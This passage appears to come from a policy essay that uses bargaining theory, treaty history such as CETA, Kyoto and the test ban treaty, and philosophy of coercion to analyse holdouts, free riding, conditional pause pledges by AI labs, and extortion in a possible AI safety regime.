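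Bargaining theory better explains why Wallonia could hold out and why it then stopped. Canada was not one of its main markets, so a delay did it little harm. Magnette's Socialist party was in opposition at the federal level and faced a rival further to the left, which probably made standing firm attractive at home. Canada and the Commission had spent seven years on the agreement and had scheduled a summit. But as the days passed, Wallonia had less to gain from holding out. It already had commitments on its main complaints, Flanders and the federal government were impatient, and if the agreement had collapsed, Wallonia would have lost those commitments and taken the blame.

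The EU also had no bypass that could work in two weeks. Reclassifying CETA or removing its investment chapter would have required a new decision by the member states, many of which had insisted on national ratification. Beginning with the Singapore agreement, the EU created a bypass by putting investment protection into a separate treaty, so that the trade part could take effect without ratification by national or regional parliaments.

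Wallonia consented to the signing of CETA but kept its veto over ratification. Most of the agreement took effect provisionally in September 2017, but the investment court could not begin work until every member state had ratified it. The Walloon parliament could therefore let exporters have most of what they wanted and still block the part it disliked most. A small state that had to approve both the signing and the ratification of an AI treaty could do the same, so its partners would be unwise to make all their concessions in exchange for its signature alone.

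## Free riding, holding out and the rules for entry into force

Wallonia could delay CETA because the EU needed Belgium's signature. Agreements about shared dangers often have the opposite problem, **free riding**, in which a state or company stays out but still benefits from the safety that others provide. Negotiators can discourage this by requiring every party's consent, but that gives each party a veto like Wallonia's.

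### Ten equal parties

The economist Scott Barrett analysed free riding on treaties in a 1994 paper and in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*. In a simple version of his argument, ten equal parties can each restrain themselves, for instance by observing a training cap. A party that restrains itself loses 10, but its restraint gives each of the ten parties, itself included, a benefit of 3. If all ten restrain themselves, each has a net gain of 30 − 10 = 20. A party that restrains itself alone has a net loss of 7, so without an agreement no party restrains itself and each gets 0.

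Suppose some of the parties form an agreement and act in their joint interest. With three members, one member's restraint costs 10 and brings the three a total of only 9, so none of them restrains itself. With four members, it brings them a total of 12, so all four restrain themselves. Together, the four restraints bring every party 12, so each member gains 12 − 10 = 2 and each outsider gains 12 at no cost.

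This four-member agreement is what economists call internally stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving. If one leaves, the other three stop, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 2. The agreement is also externally stable, meaning that no outsider gains by joining. A fifth party that joins gets 15 − 10 = 5 instead of the 12 it had outside. The ten parties together gain 80, compared with 200 if all of them took part.

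Barrett's most discouraging conclusion is that agreements achieve the smallest share of what is possible when the stakes are highest. In the table, only the benefit that each act of restraint gives every party varies.

| Benefit to each party | Members of the stable agreement | Total gain achieved | Total gain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

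When restraint is more valuable, fewer members are needed to make it worth their while, so more parties can safely stay out.

Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, report that the early models of this kind typically predicted two or three members. They contrast this with work by Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, who expected full participation because they assumed that a single departure would destroy the agreement. In the ten-party example, a party that expected the agreement to collapse would stay, since leaving would give it 0 instead of 20. But the other nine would still gain 17 each by carrying on, so the party has little reason to believe that they would stop, and it could expect 27 for leaving.

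### A clause that makes every party decisive

A **minimum participation clause** makes that threat believable by writing it into the treaty. Under the clause, the treaty binds nobody until a stated number or share of parties has joined. Most environmental treaties have such a clause.

Suppose the clause requires all ten parties to ratify. If the other nine have ratified, the last one gets 20 by ratifying and 0 by refusing. If another party has refused, a party loses nothing by ratifying, because the treaty isn't in force. No party can lose by joining, so all ten should join. The clause removes the option of staying out while the others carry on.

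However, any one of the ten can now demand payment for joining. If it refuses to join, the other nine lose a total of 180, but it also loses 20, so they may doubt that it would refuse. How much it can get depends on its patience and their alternatives.

The nine willing parties could instead rewrite the clause to require only nine, and each would then gain 17 instead of nothing. But a party that expects them to do this also expects to gain 27 as an outsider, so refusing becomes profitable again. The clause therefore prevents free riding only if it is hard to change, which also lets a holdout demand so much.

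Being decisive also gives a party no reason to join if it would rather have no treaty. If one party loses 35 from restraint instead of 10, it would be 5 worse off even if everybody took part. It needs compensation of at least 5 to join willingly, and if nobody offers that, the other nine get nothing.

Another weakness of a clause that applies only at the start is that each party can help bring the treaty into force and later leave to gain 27 instead of 20. To prevent this, the treaty would have to lapse whenever membership fell below the minimum, which would give every member a veto for as long as the treaty lasted.

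If the clause requires only nine of the ten parties, no single refusal can stop the treaty. But the party left out gains 27 while each member gains 17, so every party wants to be left out. A party might announce early and publicly that it will never join, holding out for an exemption instead of a payment. This can be just as damaging as holding out for a payment, because if two parties do it and neither gives way, all ten get nothing.

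Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice asked in a 2009 paper, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, why parties accept minimum participation clauses. In their model, countries first agree on the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. They agree on a clause that requires some countries, but not all, to join before the treaty takes effect, and even countries that do not intend to sign support it.

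The ten-party example shows why a future outsider might do so. It gains 12 from the four-member agreement that forms without a clause, 27 from one that requires nine members, and 20 from one that requires all ten, which it has to join. It would therefore prefer a requirement of nine, while a party certain to be a member would prefer ten. If nobody knew who would be left out, all of them would choose ten here, because the average gain is 20 with ten members and 18 with nine. A lower number would be better for the group if the burden of the last party's restraint exceeded its total benefit to all parties.

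A training cap is a weakest-link goal, so a lab that built the dangerous model couldn't free ride on the others' restraint, because it would destroy the safety that restraint was meant to provide. The cap may therefore not need a clause that lets it take effect only if every capable lab joins. Such a clause would still protect the other labs from having to limit their training under a cap that did not work.

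### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Labs have no treaty, but each can attach a similar condition to its own promise. A lab that slows alone risks losing commercially to its competitors, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* points out. More than a thousand employees of AI companies made the same point in the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and asked the US government to support tools for slowing all the leading developers at once. A lab gives up almost nothing by pledging to slow down only if the others do, since the pledge has no effect until they act.

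Anthropic made the best-known pledge of this kind in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Once systems exist to check that developers worldwide have really stopped, the company expects to slow or temporarily halt its own work if "other developers at or near the frontier" do the same "in a verifiable manner." This is a prediction, not a binding promise, and it depends on technology that does not yet exist. The pledge's wording also determines who could prevent a pause.

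The phrase "other developers" could mean all of them, which would give every developer near the frontier a veto over Anthropic's pause, or only enough of them to make a pause worthwhile, in which case perhaps none has a veto. Elsewhere the essay says that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", which supports the looser reading. "Well-resourced" also suggests that Anthropic would not wait for a small start-up.

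"Near the frontier" is even vaguer. In the earlier example, three outside labs trail the leaders by 3, 4 and 12 months. On the strict reading, one of them would have a veto if the limit were three months, two if it were six months, and all three if it were a year.

Fortune (2026) presumed that Anthropic meant competitors including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. These are all American companies, so at least one developer from another country would also have to join to meet the condition about multiple countries. If all the plausible candidates were Chinese, they would together form a blocking coalition, and the Chinese government would also have a veto if it could keep them from joining.

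The small compute provider D is not a developer, so the pledge doesn't require it to pause. But D could still have a practical veto, because the pledge depends on pauses being "verifiable". If a lab rents many of its chips from D, others may need D's records to confirm that the lab has stopped. Anthropic notes that a credible pause must settle what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The adjudicator can prevent the pause by declaring that there isn't enough evidence that the condition has been met.

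When several labs make conditional pledges to pause, the most demanding condition can cause all of them to fail. Suppose labs A and B each promise to pause if at least two other participants take part, while lab C promises to pause only if all three others do. The fourth participant, D, would take part by refusing to host frontier training. If D declines, C's condition fails and C does not pause. A and B then have only each other, so their conditions fail too. D therefore has a veto over all three labs, although only C required D to take part. If A and B had each required only one partner, they would have paused without C or D.

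A treaty avoids some of this confusion because everybody ratifies the same text and one office counts the ratifications. Competing American companies may not be free to do the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a formal agreement to pause as a restriction of output, which American antitrust law generally condemns without considering the reasons. A lab that decides for itself whether to pause runs little risk, because there is no agreement to prosecute. Separate contracts between each lab and a common auditor might be more defensible, but one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work. Features such as commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause reliable, but they are also evidence of an agreement between competitors.

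Permission from federal authorities would not fully solve the problem. Felstead points out that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal decisions about whom to prosecute, and that private plaintiffs could sue for triple damages. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because developers who stopped to obey the law would not be conspiring.

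Labs have taken some steps without waiting for their rivals. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. OpenAI said that its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In the ten-party example, no party would show restraint on its own, so the example leaves something out, perhaps the private benefits of better security and a good reputation. But these steps were modest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects at Anthropic continued during the delay, and OpenAI still wanted common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind.

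Amodei does not expect everyone to comply voluntarily. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his second essay: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

### Several holdouts at once

When a regime needs the separate consent of several parties, their combined demands can be too high even if each party asks for only a little. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot worked this out in 1838 for producers of copper and zinc, both of which a manufacturer needs to make brass.

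Suppose many companies are considering a safety certificate that costs nothing to issue. Its value to them is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so at a total price of *P*, a share 1 − *P* of the companies adopt it. The certificate needs permission from *n* separate holders, each of whom sets a price without consulting the others. A holder that charges *p* earns *p*(1 − *P*).

Raising *p* slightly brings in more from each company that adopts but means fewer companies adopt. The two effects balance when *p* = 1 − *P*. Every holder makes the same calculation, so the total price is *P* = *n*(1 − *P*), which gives *P* = *n*/(*n* + 1). The share of companies that adopt is 1/(*n* + 1).

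| Separate holders | Price each charges | Total price | Companies that adopt | Holders' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.09 |

Nine holders that each set a modest price do more harm than a single seller charging one large price, even to themselves. If they acted as a single seller, they would cut the total price from 0.90 to 0.50, five times as many companies would adopt the certificate, and the holders' combined income would almost triple. No holder will cut its price alone, because it would bear the whole reduction while the others shared the extra customers.

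In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller described a similar pattern in Moscow, where shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Different bodies held the rights to sell, lease and occupy each shop, so a trader needed agreement from all of them. Heller called this an **anticommons**, a resource that is underused because too many people can exclude others from it. In 2000 James Buchanan and Yong Yoon used Cournot's mathematics to show that this problem mirrors the overuse of a common pasture, where nobody can exclude anyone else.

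Cournot's result holds only if each consent is indispensable. If four cloud providers could each do the same job, competition would push their prices down. The result also assumes that the holders set prices for many buyers without knowing exactly how much each would pay. Three labs negotiating with D could instead look for a deal that suits everyone. The result is more relevant to a standard that hundreds of companies might adopt, where each needs, for example, an auditor's approval, a provider's records and a licence for the monitoring software.

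### Unanimity and private information

Even negotiators who meet everybody in person have to judge whether a refusal is sincere. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that Amodei's proposed rules impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb and start-ups cannot, Ya Libnan reports. If he is right, some small companies would refuse such rules because they could not afford them. But companies that could afford them also have reason to say they cannot, and outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart.

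George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 how much damage this can do in a large group. Suppose a regime costs 10 per party and is worth either 5 or 25 to each party with equal probability. The average value is 15, so a large group would almost certainly gain from it. Only the party itself knows its value, and it can refuse to take part.

If each party has to pay 10, the regime goes ahead only if they all value it at 25. The chance of this is one in four with two parties, about one in a thousand with ten, and about one in a million with 20. Charging parties according to what they say the regime is worth to them would not work in a large group, because one party's claim would hardly ever determine whether the regime went ahead. A party that valued it at 25 would therefore claim to value it at 5 and pay at most 5, which is too little to cover the cost of 10 per party.

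The organisers can discourage such lies by cancelling the regime whenever too many parties claim a low value, so that a party that understates its value risks losing the regime. With many parties, however, this rule would cancel it most of the time. Mailath and Postlewaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, the probability of agreement falls towards zero as the group grows with any payment scheme, even when everybody knows that the group as a whole would gain.

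A requirement of unanimity is fragile even when nobody lies or bargains. If each of 20 parties is 95 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. With 44 parties it is 10 per cent. These figures assume that the decisions are independent. If governments followed one another's lead, unanimity would be more likely, and if all 20 always decided alike, the chance would be 95 per cent. There is still reason to expect difficulty reaching unanimity when the list of required members is long, even if each one seems likely to agree.

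### Kyoto after the American withdrawal

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions, could enter into force only after at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent of those emissions, Russia for 17.4, Japan for 8.5 and Australia for 2.1.

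| Countries that stay out | Share that could still ratify | Could the protocol enter into force? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.4% | Yes |
| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.3% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

No country, not even the United States, originally had a large enough share of the counted emissions to block the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, it could not enter into force without Russia, which had 17.4 per cent, although neither the rule nor Russia's share had changed. Japan fell less than half a percentage point short of also having a veto.

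Russia used its position to bargain. At a conference in Marrakesh later that year, the other parties nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests, to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the European Union accepted terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol in November, and it came into force on 16 February 2005.

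The timing suggests an exchange, but nobody published one, and it is hard to say how much of the delay was bargaining. Russia's emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 with the collapse of Soviet industry, so it could meet its target without doing anything and sell its unused allowance. It therefore had less reason to demand compensation than a country facing real cuts. But the American withdrawal had removed the largest likely buyer of that allowance, and Putin's economic adviser Andrei Illarionov argued publicly that the protocol would harm growth, so some of Russia's hesitation may have been sincere.

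The entry rule applied only once, when the Kyoto Protocol took effect. Canada left in 2012, having missed its target by a wide margin, and the protocol continued without it. The ten-party example predicts this kind of departure when a clause applies only at the start.

### The 44 states of the Test Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a stricter clause, under which the treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors when the negotiators drew up the list. Each of them has a formal veto, while ratification by any other country has no effect on entry into force. Tonga's ratification in July 2026, the 179th, therefore brought the treaty no closer to entering into force.

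Several governments, including Britain, Russia and China, wanted the clause so that they would not be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. Their fear of free riding was reasonable, but India had already said it would not sign, so the clause gave a veto to a state that openly opposed the treaty.

India had used another veto to stop the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. The supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996. This was an unusual route for a disarmament treaty, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. It let the supporters bypass India's veto over adoption in a few weeks. But the adopted text also gave India a veto over entry into force, which still stands thirty years later.

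Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the test ban treaty before it can enter into force have not done so, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Most of the nine aren't small actors, but North Korea can block entry into force just as the United States can.

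The missing states have security reasons for keeping the option to test, and many are waiting for a rival to act first. Unlike Russia's delay over Kyoto, this deadlock does not look like a dispute over concessions. Offering concessions to one state would not bring the treaty into force unless the other eight also agreed.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had much of its intended effect without entering into force. More than 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades, The Korea Times reports. A preparatory commission in Vienna has brought more than 90 per cent of a planned network of 337 monitoring facilities into service, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. The treaty may not be the only cause of the decline in testing, since the United States stopped in 1992, before anyone had signed it. A safety regime for AI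 could similarly begin to build its monitoring and establish a norm while a holdout kept it from entering into force.

But while the deadlock lasts, restraint depends on voluntary moratoriums. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he intended to resume American testing to keep pace with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both countries deny it. On-site inspections could help to settle such a dispute, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force.

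### Agreements that grow one member at a time

The Test Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 listed states ratify it, but a regime could also begin with a few members and admit others later. Grabisch and colleagues model this with four countries. Pollution harms three of them but not the fourth. The countries join or leave one at a time, and each considers whether its next step would make it better off.

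If countries can leave an agreement freely, it always stops growing at two members. For example, when the two richest countries have an agreement, the third country harmed by the pollution gets a payoff of 2.557 by staying out and would get only 2.414 by joining. Two members achieve about 28 per cent of the emissions cut that all four countries could achieve together.

Grabisch and colleagues then add a penalty for leaving, such as a payment or a damaged reputation. If the penalty is at least 1.424, no country leaves an agreement of all four. That is high, nearly a third of what the fourth country earns outside, and a country that is better off outside still has no reason to join. By their probabilities, the process reaches full membership only 19 per cent of the time, when the country that pollution does not harm happens to be the first member. In the other 81 per cent it stops at two members,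 as before.

*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig 2026) studies agreements that can merge into larger ones. An agreement forms only if everyone in it consents, but a single member may be enough to end it. Heitzig proves that an agreement including everybody lasts once it has formed. This result is more encouraging than Barrett's mainly because Heitzig assumes that ending an agreement ends it for all its members, so nobody can free ride by leaving while the others carry on.

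Parties in his model can still hold out over shares. Everyone could gain from a full agreement, but its terms depend on the arrangements in force when the parties sign it, and the parties those terms favour least can refuse and wait for better ones. He shows that a full agreement forms if there are only three players, if the players are impatient enough, or if everyone prefers every version of it to any smaller arrangement. It is not known whether one always forms in other cases. He earlier constructed an example in which two pairs formed and dissolved agreements forever, but it fails under his current, stricter definition of rational behaviour.

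Agreement is harder to guarantee in this model when the players are patient, because they lose less by waiting. If they value the next period at 90 per cent of the present one, the group loses a tenth of the long-run gain from full agreement by delaying one period. At 99 per cent, it loses a hundredth. Faster negotiation has the same effect, since less time passes between offers. Heitzig notes that automated negotiators could reduce the interval from years to seconds, so players would lose almost nothing by refusing one more offer.

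## Telling hard bargaining from extortion

A holdout seeks better terms by withholding consent that others need, and many holdouts do nothing wrong. A company that would lose business under a cap can reasonably ask for compensation before it joins. An extortionist also gets a concession in return for cooperating, so the concession alone doesn't show whether it was won by hard bargaining or extortion. The two differ in what would happen to the others if they refused the demand, and in whether the others had a right to something better.

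- An **offer** is a proposal that leaves the other side no worse off if it refuses.
- A **threat** is a proposal that leaves the other side worse off if it refuses, made in order to secure its agreement.
- A **warning** describes a bad consequence that the speaker has not arranged as a means of pressure. If D truthfully says that inspections would bankrupt it, that is a warning.
- **Exploitation** means taking unfair advantage of somebody's weak position. An offer can be exploitative even if both sides gain from it.
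- **Extortion** means obtaining a concession by threatening to leave others worse off than they are entitled to be.

### Worse off than what?

Philosophers call the situation used for this comparison the **baseline**. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, "your money or your life" is robbery when a man in an alley says it, but may be a life-saving offer when a pharmaceutical company does. Refusing may lead to death in both cases, but the robber's victim would have been safe if he had left her alone, while the patient was already ill.

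Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay started the modern debate, took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events". This can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two can differ. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat another person. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

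In Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion*, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often because the proposer would violate their rights. The threat coerces them only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. If the labs could bypass D for 10, for instance, they would have a reasonable alternative to paying it 51, so even a wrongful threat from D would not coerce them.

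D's case depends on the same choice of baseline. Suppose D would stay out of the cap if nobody paid it. Compared with that outcome, the labs lose nothing by rejecting D's price, so D is making an offer. But if D owes other people restraint, the labs were already entitled to its cooperation, and D is threatening to withhold it.

The argument for such a duty is that D's chips could help somebody build a model that endangers people who never accepted the risk. We don't normally pay people to refrain from endangering others. Against this, D trains no models, its customers may be doing nothing illegal, and the labs created most of the danger that the cap addresses. The duty seems strong if D knows that a customer is using its chips to evade the cap, and much weaker if D merely declines to keep expensive records. Even a real duty would not settle who should bear the cost. Governments can compel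 landowners to sell land for a railway, but usually compensate them. (Whether D has a right to refuse at all is a separate question about the legitimacy of its veto.)

The predictive baseline is not fully neutral, because it depends on D's interests. In the earlier version of the example in which the cap was worth 41 to D and joining cost it 4, D would have joined anyway if it had no chance of being paid. Its announcement that it will stay out unless it gets 31 therefore makes the labs worse off than they could otherwise have expected. The announcement is a threat on this baseline, even though D may be entitled to stay out.

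Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline for a different reason. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) illustrates it with a merchant who raises his prices, which leaves his customers worse off than before, although he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed comparing the outcome with what would happen without the proposer's intervention. This test separates two situations D could be in that the power indices treat alike. If D runs the only facility that can check training records, the labs would have no cap without D, so its refusal takes nothing from them. If D's chips would help a customer break a cap that otherwise works, the cap would hold without D, so its refusal to join makes the labs worse off.

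### Four demands by D

In the payment example, joining the cap costs D 4, and an equal split of the gain pays it 51. The table applies the baselines to four demands D might make, on the assumption that D would stay out without a deal and had no plans for the dangerous project. The first column uses the predictive account, under which a demand counts as extortion if refusing it leaves the labs worse off than if D had made no demand.

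| What D demands | Extortion on the predictive account? | Extortion if D owes no restraint? | Extortion if D owes restraint at its own expense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its real costs of 4 | No | No | Yes |
| A share of the gains, through a payment of 51 | No | No | Yes |
| An unrelated favour, such as support for a merger | No | No | Yes |
| Payment not to start a dangerous project | Yes | No | Yes |

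None of the accounts distinguishes between asking for costs, a share of the gains or a favour, because they concern what happens if the labs refuse, and D would stay out in all three cases. People who think 4 is a fair price and 51 is outrageous are therefore probably objecting to exploitation. Judging whether a price is exploitative requires a standard of fair prices, which a baseline doesn't supply.

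An unrelated favour can also be objectionable because it harms people outside the negotiation. If the labs help D win approval for a merger that raises prices, D's customers pay more even though they had no part in the deal. Romania and Bulgaria's demand for visa-free travel during the CETA talks was also unrelated to the agreement, but Canada could decide for itself whether to grant it.

The demand for payment not to start a dangerous project differs because D would create the danger in order to sell its removal. Under the middle column, this is not extortion, but only if the labs have no right to be free of the danger. That is hard to accept for a project that might cause mass harm, even one that no law yet forbids, and easier to accept for something merely annoying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Michael Gorr counted even mild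 cases as coercive. If Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change his habits for a fee, Gorr would say that Smith coerces Jones. On that view, almost any charge for giving up a disliked activity is coercive, which is too broad for judging a regime that restricts lawful business.

D might also be bluffing. The legal scholar Mitchell Berman defended the view that threats are wrong because the threatened act is wrong. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that this explanation is inadequate, because a convincing bluff is likely to be more wrongful than a false warning about harm from another source. If D falsely says that it will train a dangerous model, it does something worse than if it falsely says that a stranger will, although nobody is going to train one in either case.

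An offer can also depend on earlier misconduct. Nozick argued that employers acting within their rights do not coerce workers whose only alternative to a bad job is starvation. *Coercive wage offers* (Zimmerman 1981) disputes this analysis, using the example of a destitute person on an island to whom an employer offers work for a pittance. If the employer has prevented anyone from building a boat, Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive, because the right comparison is with what the worker could have done without that interference. Similarly, if D is the only provider that can check training records because it bought and closed its rival E, the labs could complain about its price even though D threatens nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement may be largely verbal, since the coercion could lie in blocking the boats rather than in the offer.

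The labs can threaten D too. They might tell D that its customers will leave if it stays out. This statement is a warning if a narrower agreement would require its members to use inspected providers. If the labs would move their business only to punish D, the statement is a threat on the predictive baseline. But it probably isn't extortion unless the labs would break existing contracts, because D isn't entitled to their future business.

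### How an unused threat earns 9.5

Suppose the labs again bargain as one party, and a deal with D would produce a gain of 100. If talks fail, both sides get zero, so Nash's rule gives each side 50. Before the talks begin, D finds a way to commit itself to spending 1, if there is no deal, on something that would leave the labs 20 worse off.

1. The disagreement point moves from zero for both sides to −1 for D and −20 for the labs.
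2. A deal is now better than no deal by 121 in total, because it still produces 100 and also avoids losses of 21.
3. Each side receives half of this, 60.5, on top of its new disagreement point.
4. D gets 59.5 and the labs get 40.5.

D has gained 9.5 without hurting anybody or losing the 1. In general, it gains half the difference between what the labs would lose if it carried out the threat and what it would lose itself. If each side would lose 20, D gains nothing from the threat. If D would lose 1 and the labs 200, the threat leaves D with 149.5 and the labs with −49.5. The labs would then have been better off if nobody had proposed the cap.

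Nash's original 1950 solution did not include threats. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended it to let each side choose a threat before bargaining. If the labs can also commit to spending 2 to make D lose 30, a breakdown would leave the labs with −22 and D with −31. D's share of an agreement then falls to 45.5 and the labs' share rises to 54.5. Neither side spends anything if they agree, but a failed negotiation would now destroy 53 units that were not at risk before.

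### What makes a threat believable

The calculation assumes that D will carry out its threat. But once talks have failed, D would gain nothing by spending 1 to carry it out, so it would do better not to. If the labs expect D to realize this, they can ignore the threat and offer 50.

Like a negotiator who makes himself unable to concede, D needs a way to limit its later choices. It could sign a contract with a penalty greater than 1 for failing to carry out its threat, or give the decision to someone with firm instructions. It might also want a reputation for carrying out threats, if it expects to bargain again. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two sides interact indefinitely than in Nash's single negotiation. A regime that renegotiates its terms every year would give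 D more chances to build such a reputation.

A threat can work even if the victim isn't certain it will be carried out. In lectures on blackmail in 1959, Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst of nuclear strategy, worked out how likely punishment must seem before a victim gives in. If the labs pay, they keep 40.5. If they refuse, they keep 50 if D backs down and end up with −20 if D carries out its threat. Refusing can therefore gain them 9.5 over paying, but D's acting on the threat would leave them 70 worse off than if it backed down. They should pay if they think D is more than 14 per cent likely to act, since 9.5 is 14 per cent of 70. Without the added harm, a breakdown would leave the labs with zero, and the threshold would be 19 per cent.

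Such low figures help explain a tactic that Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Few people would believe that a government would deliberately start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, but it can take steps that make an accidental war more likely. Likewise, D may be unable to convince the labs that it would knowingly help build a catastrophic model. It could instead stop checking its customers during the talks, so that the labs would worry about who was renting its chips.

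Harm can follow even when nobody wants it, because the side making the threat doesn't know how much the other will pay. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares coercers to poker players, who see their own cards but not their opponents'. If D thinks the labs will pay 70 but they won't go above 60, its commitment may force it to carry out a threat that leaves everyone worse off.

### Refusing to pay, and what refusal costs

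If D knew that the labs would never pay more because of a threat, it would have no reason to make one. A policy of refusal works by deterring threats, so others have to know about it and believe it before they invest in the means to do harm. The policy fails if D misjudges the labs' resolve, wants to hurt them anyway, or has already made an irreversible commitment.

Suppose ten actors like D each negotiate a separate deal with the labs. If the labs are known to pay, all ten make the threat, and the labs lose 95 in total. If the labs refuse and nine actors are deterred, the tenth carries out its threat and the labs lose 70. If only eight are deterred, the labs lose 140. Refusing therefore leaves the labs better off only if less than 14 per cent of these actors carry out their threats anyway, the same figure as in Ellsberg's calculation.

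This averaging makes sense for losses that the labs can survive, but it helps little if a single executed threat means the release of a dangerous model that nobody can recall. Refusing is also hard at the time, when paying 9.5 looks much better than risking 60.5. Some governments have dealt with this by taking the decision away from the victims. In 1991, for example, Italy passed a law that let the authorities freeze the assets of kidnapped people's families. Kidnappings for ransom became much rarer during the 1990s, although police work also improved. The law also gave families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the police.

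The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a compromise for cases in which the sides honestly disagree about what is fair. The labs would accept an excessive demand often enough to save most deals, but not often enough to make the demand profitable. D gets 59.5 if they accept and −1 if they refuse, compared with 50 for a fair demand, so D gains nothing on average by asking for extra if they accept no more than 84 per cent of the time. If D made the demand anyway, the labs would still refuse and lose heavily about one time in six.

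William Press and Freeman Dyson used "extortion" in a different sense in a 2012 paper on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Press and Dyson found strategies that respond to the previous round and ensure that one player's average gain above 1 is, say, three times the other's. Against one such strategy, the other player does best by cooperating every time, which brings it an average of 1.91 per round and the extortionist 3.73. The extortionist needs many rounds to enforce this unequal division through its later moves, so the result is relevant to members who deal with each other every month but not to a single decision about whether to sign.

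### Bargaining rules and the reward for threats

An arbitrator, or a treaty that refers disputes to one, could apply a rule for dividing the gains that gives less weight to threats. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) proposes the cooperative-competitive or **coco value** for two players who can pay each other. The players equally split the largest total they could achieve together, then adjust the split by the result of a hypothetical contest in which each tries to maximise half the difference between its own payoff and the other's.

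In one of their examples, two hot-dog sellers, one earning $1 per hot dog and the other $2, choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. They make the most together, $240, if the low earner takes the airport and the high earner takes the beach. If they compete, both go to the beach, where the low earner makes $50 and the high earner makes $100. The coco value splits the $240 equally, then moves half of the $50 gap between their competitive earnings from the low earner to the high earner. The low earner gets $120 − $25 = $95 and the high earner gets $120 + $25 = $145.

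The coco value still rewards threats, because it treats the ability to do damage the same way as the ability to earn more. In D's case, half the total is 50, and D can win the imaginary contest by 9.5 by refusing a deal and inflicting the harm, so it gets 59.5, as before. Kalai and Kalai point out that their rule gives the same result as the main earlier solutions, including Nash's, for two fully informed players who can pay each other. One of their axioms is that losing an available action can never improve a player's result. That seems reasonable for an action such as selling at the beach, but it also means that D can never lose by acquiring a new way to hurt the labs.

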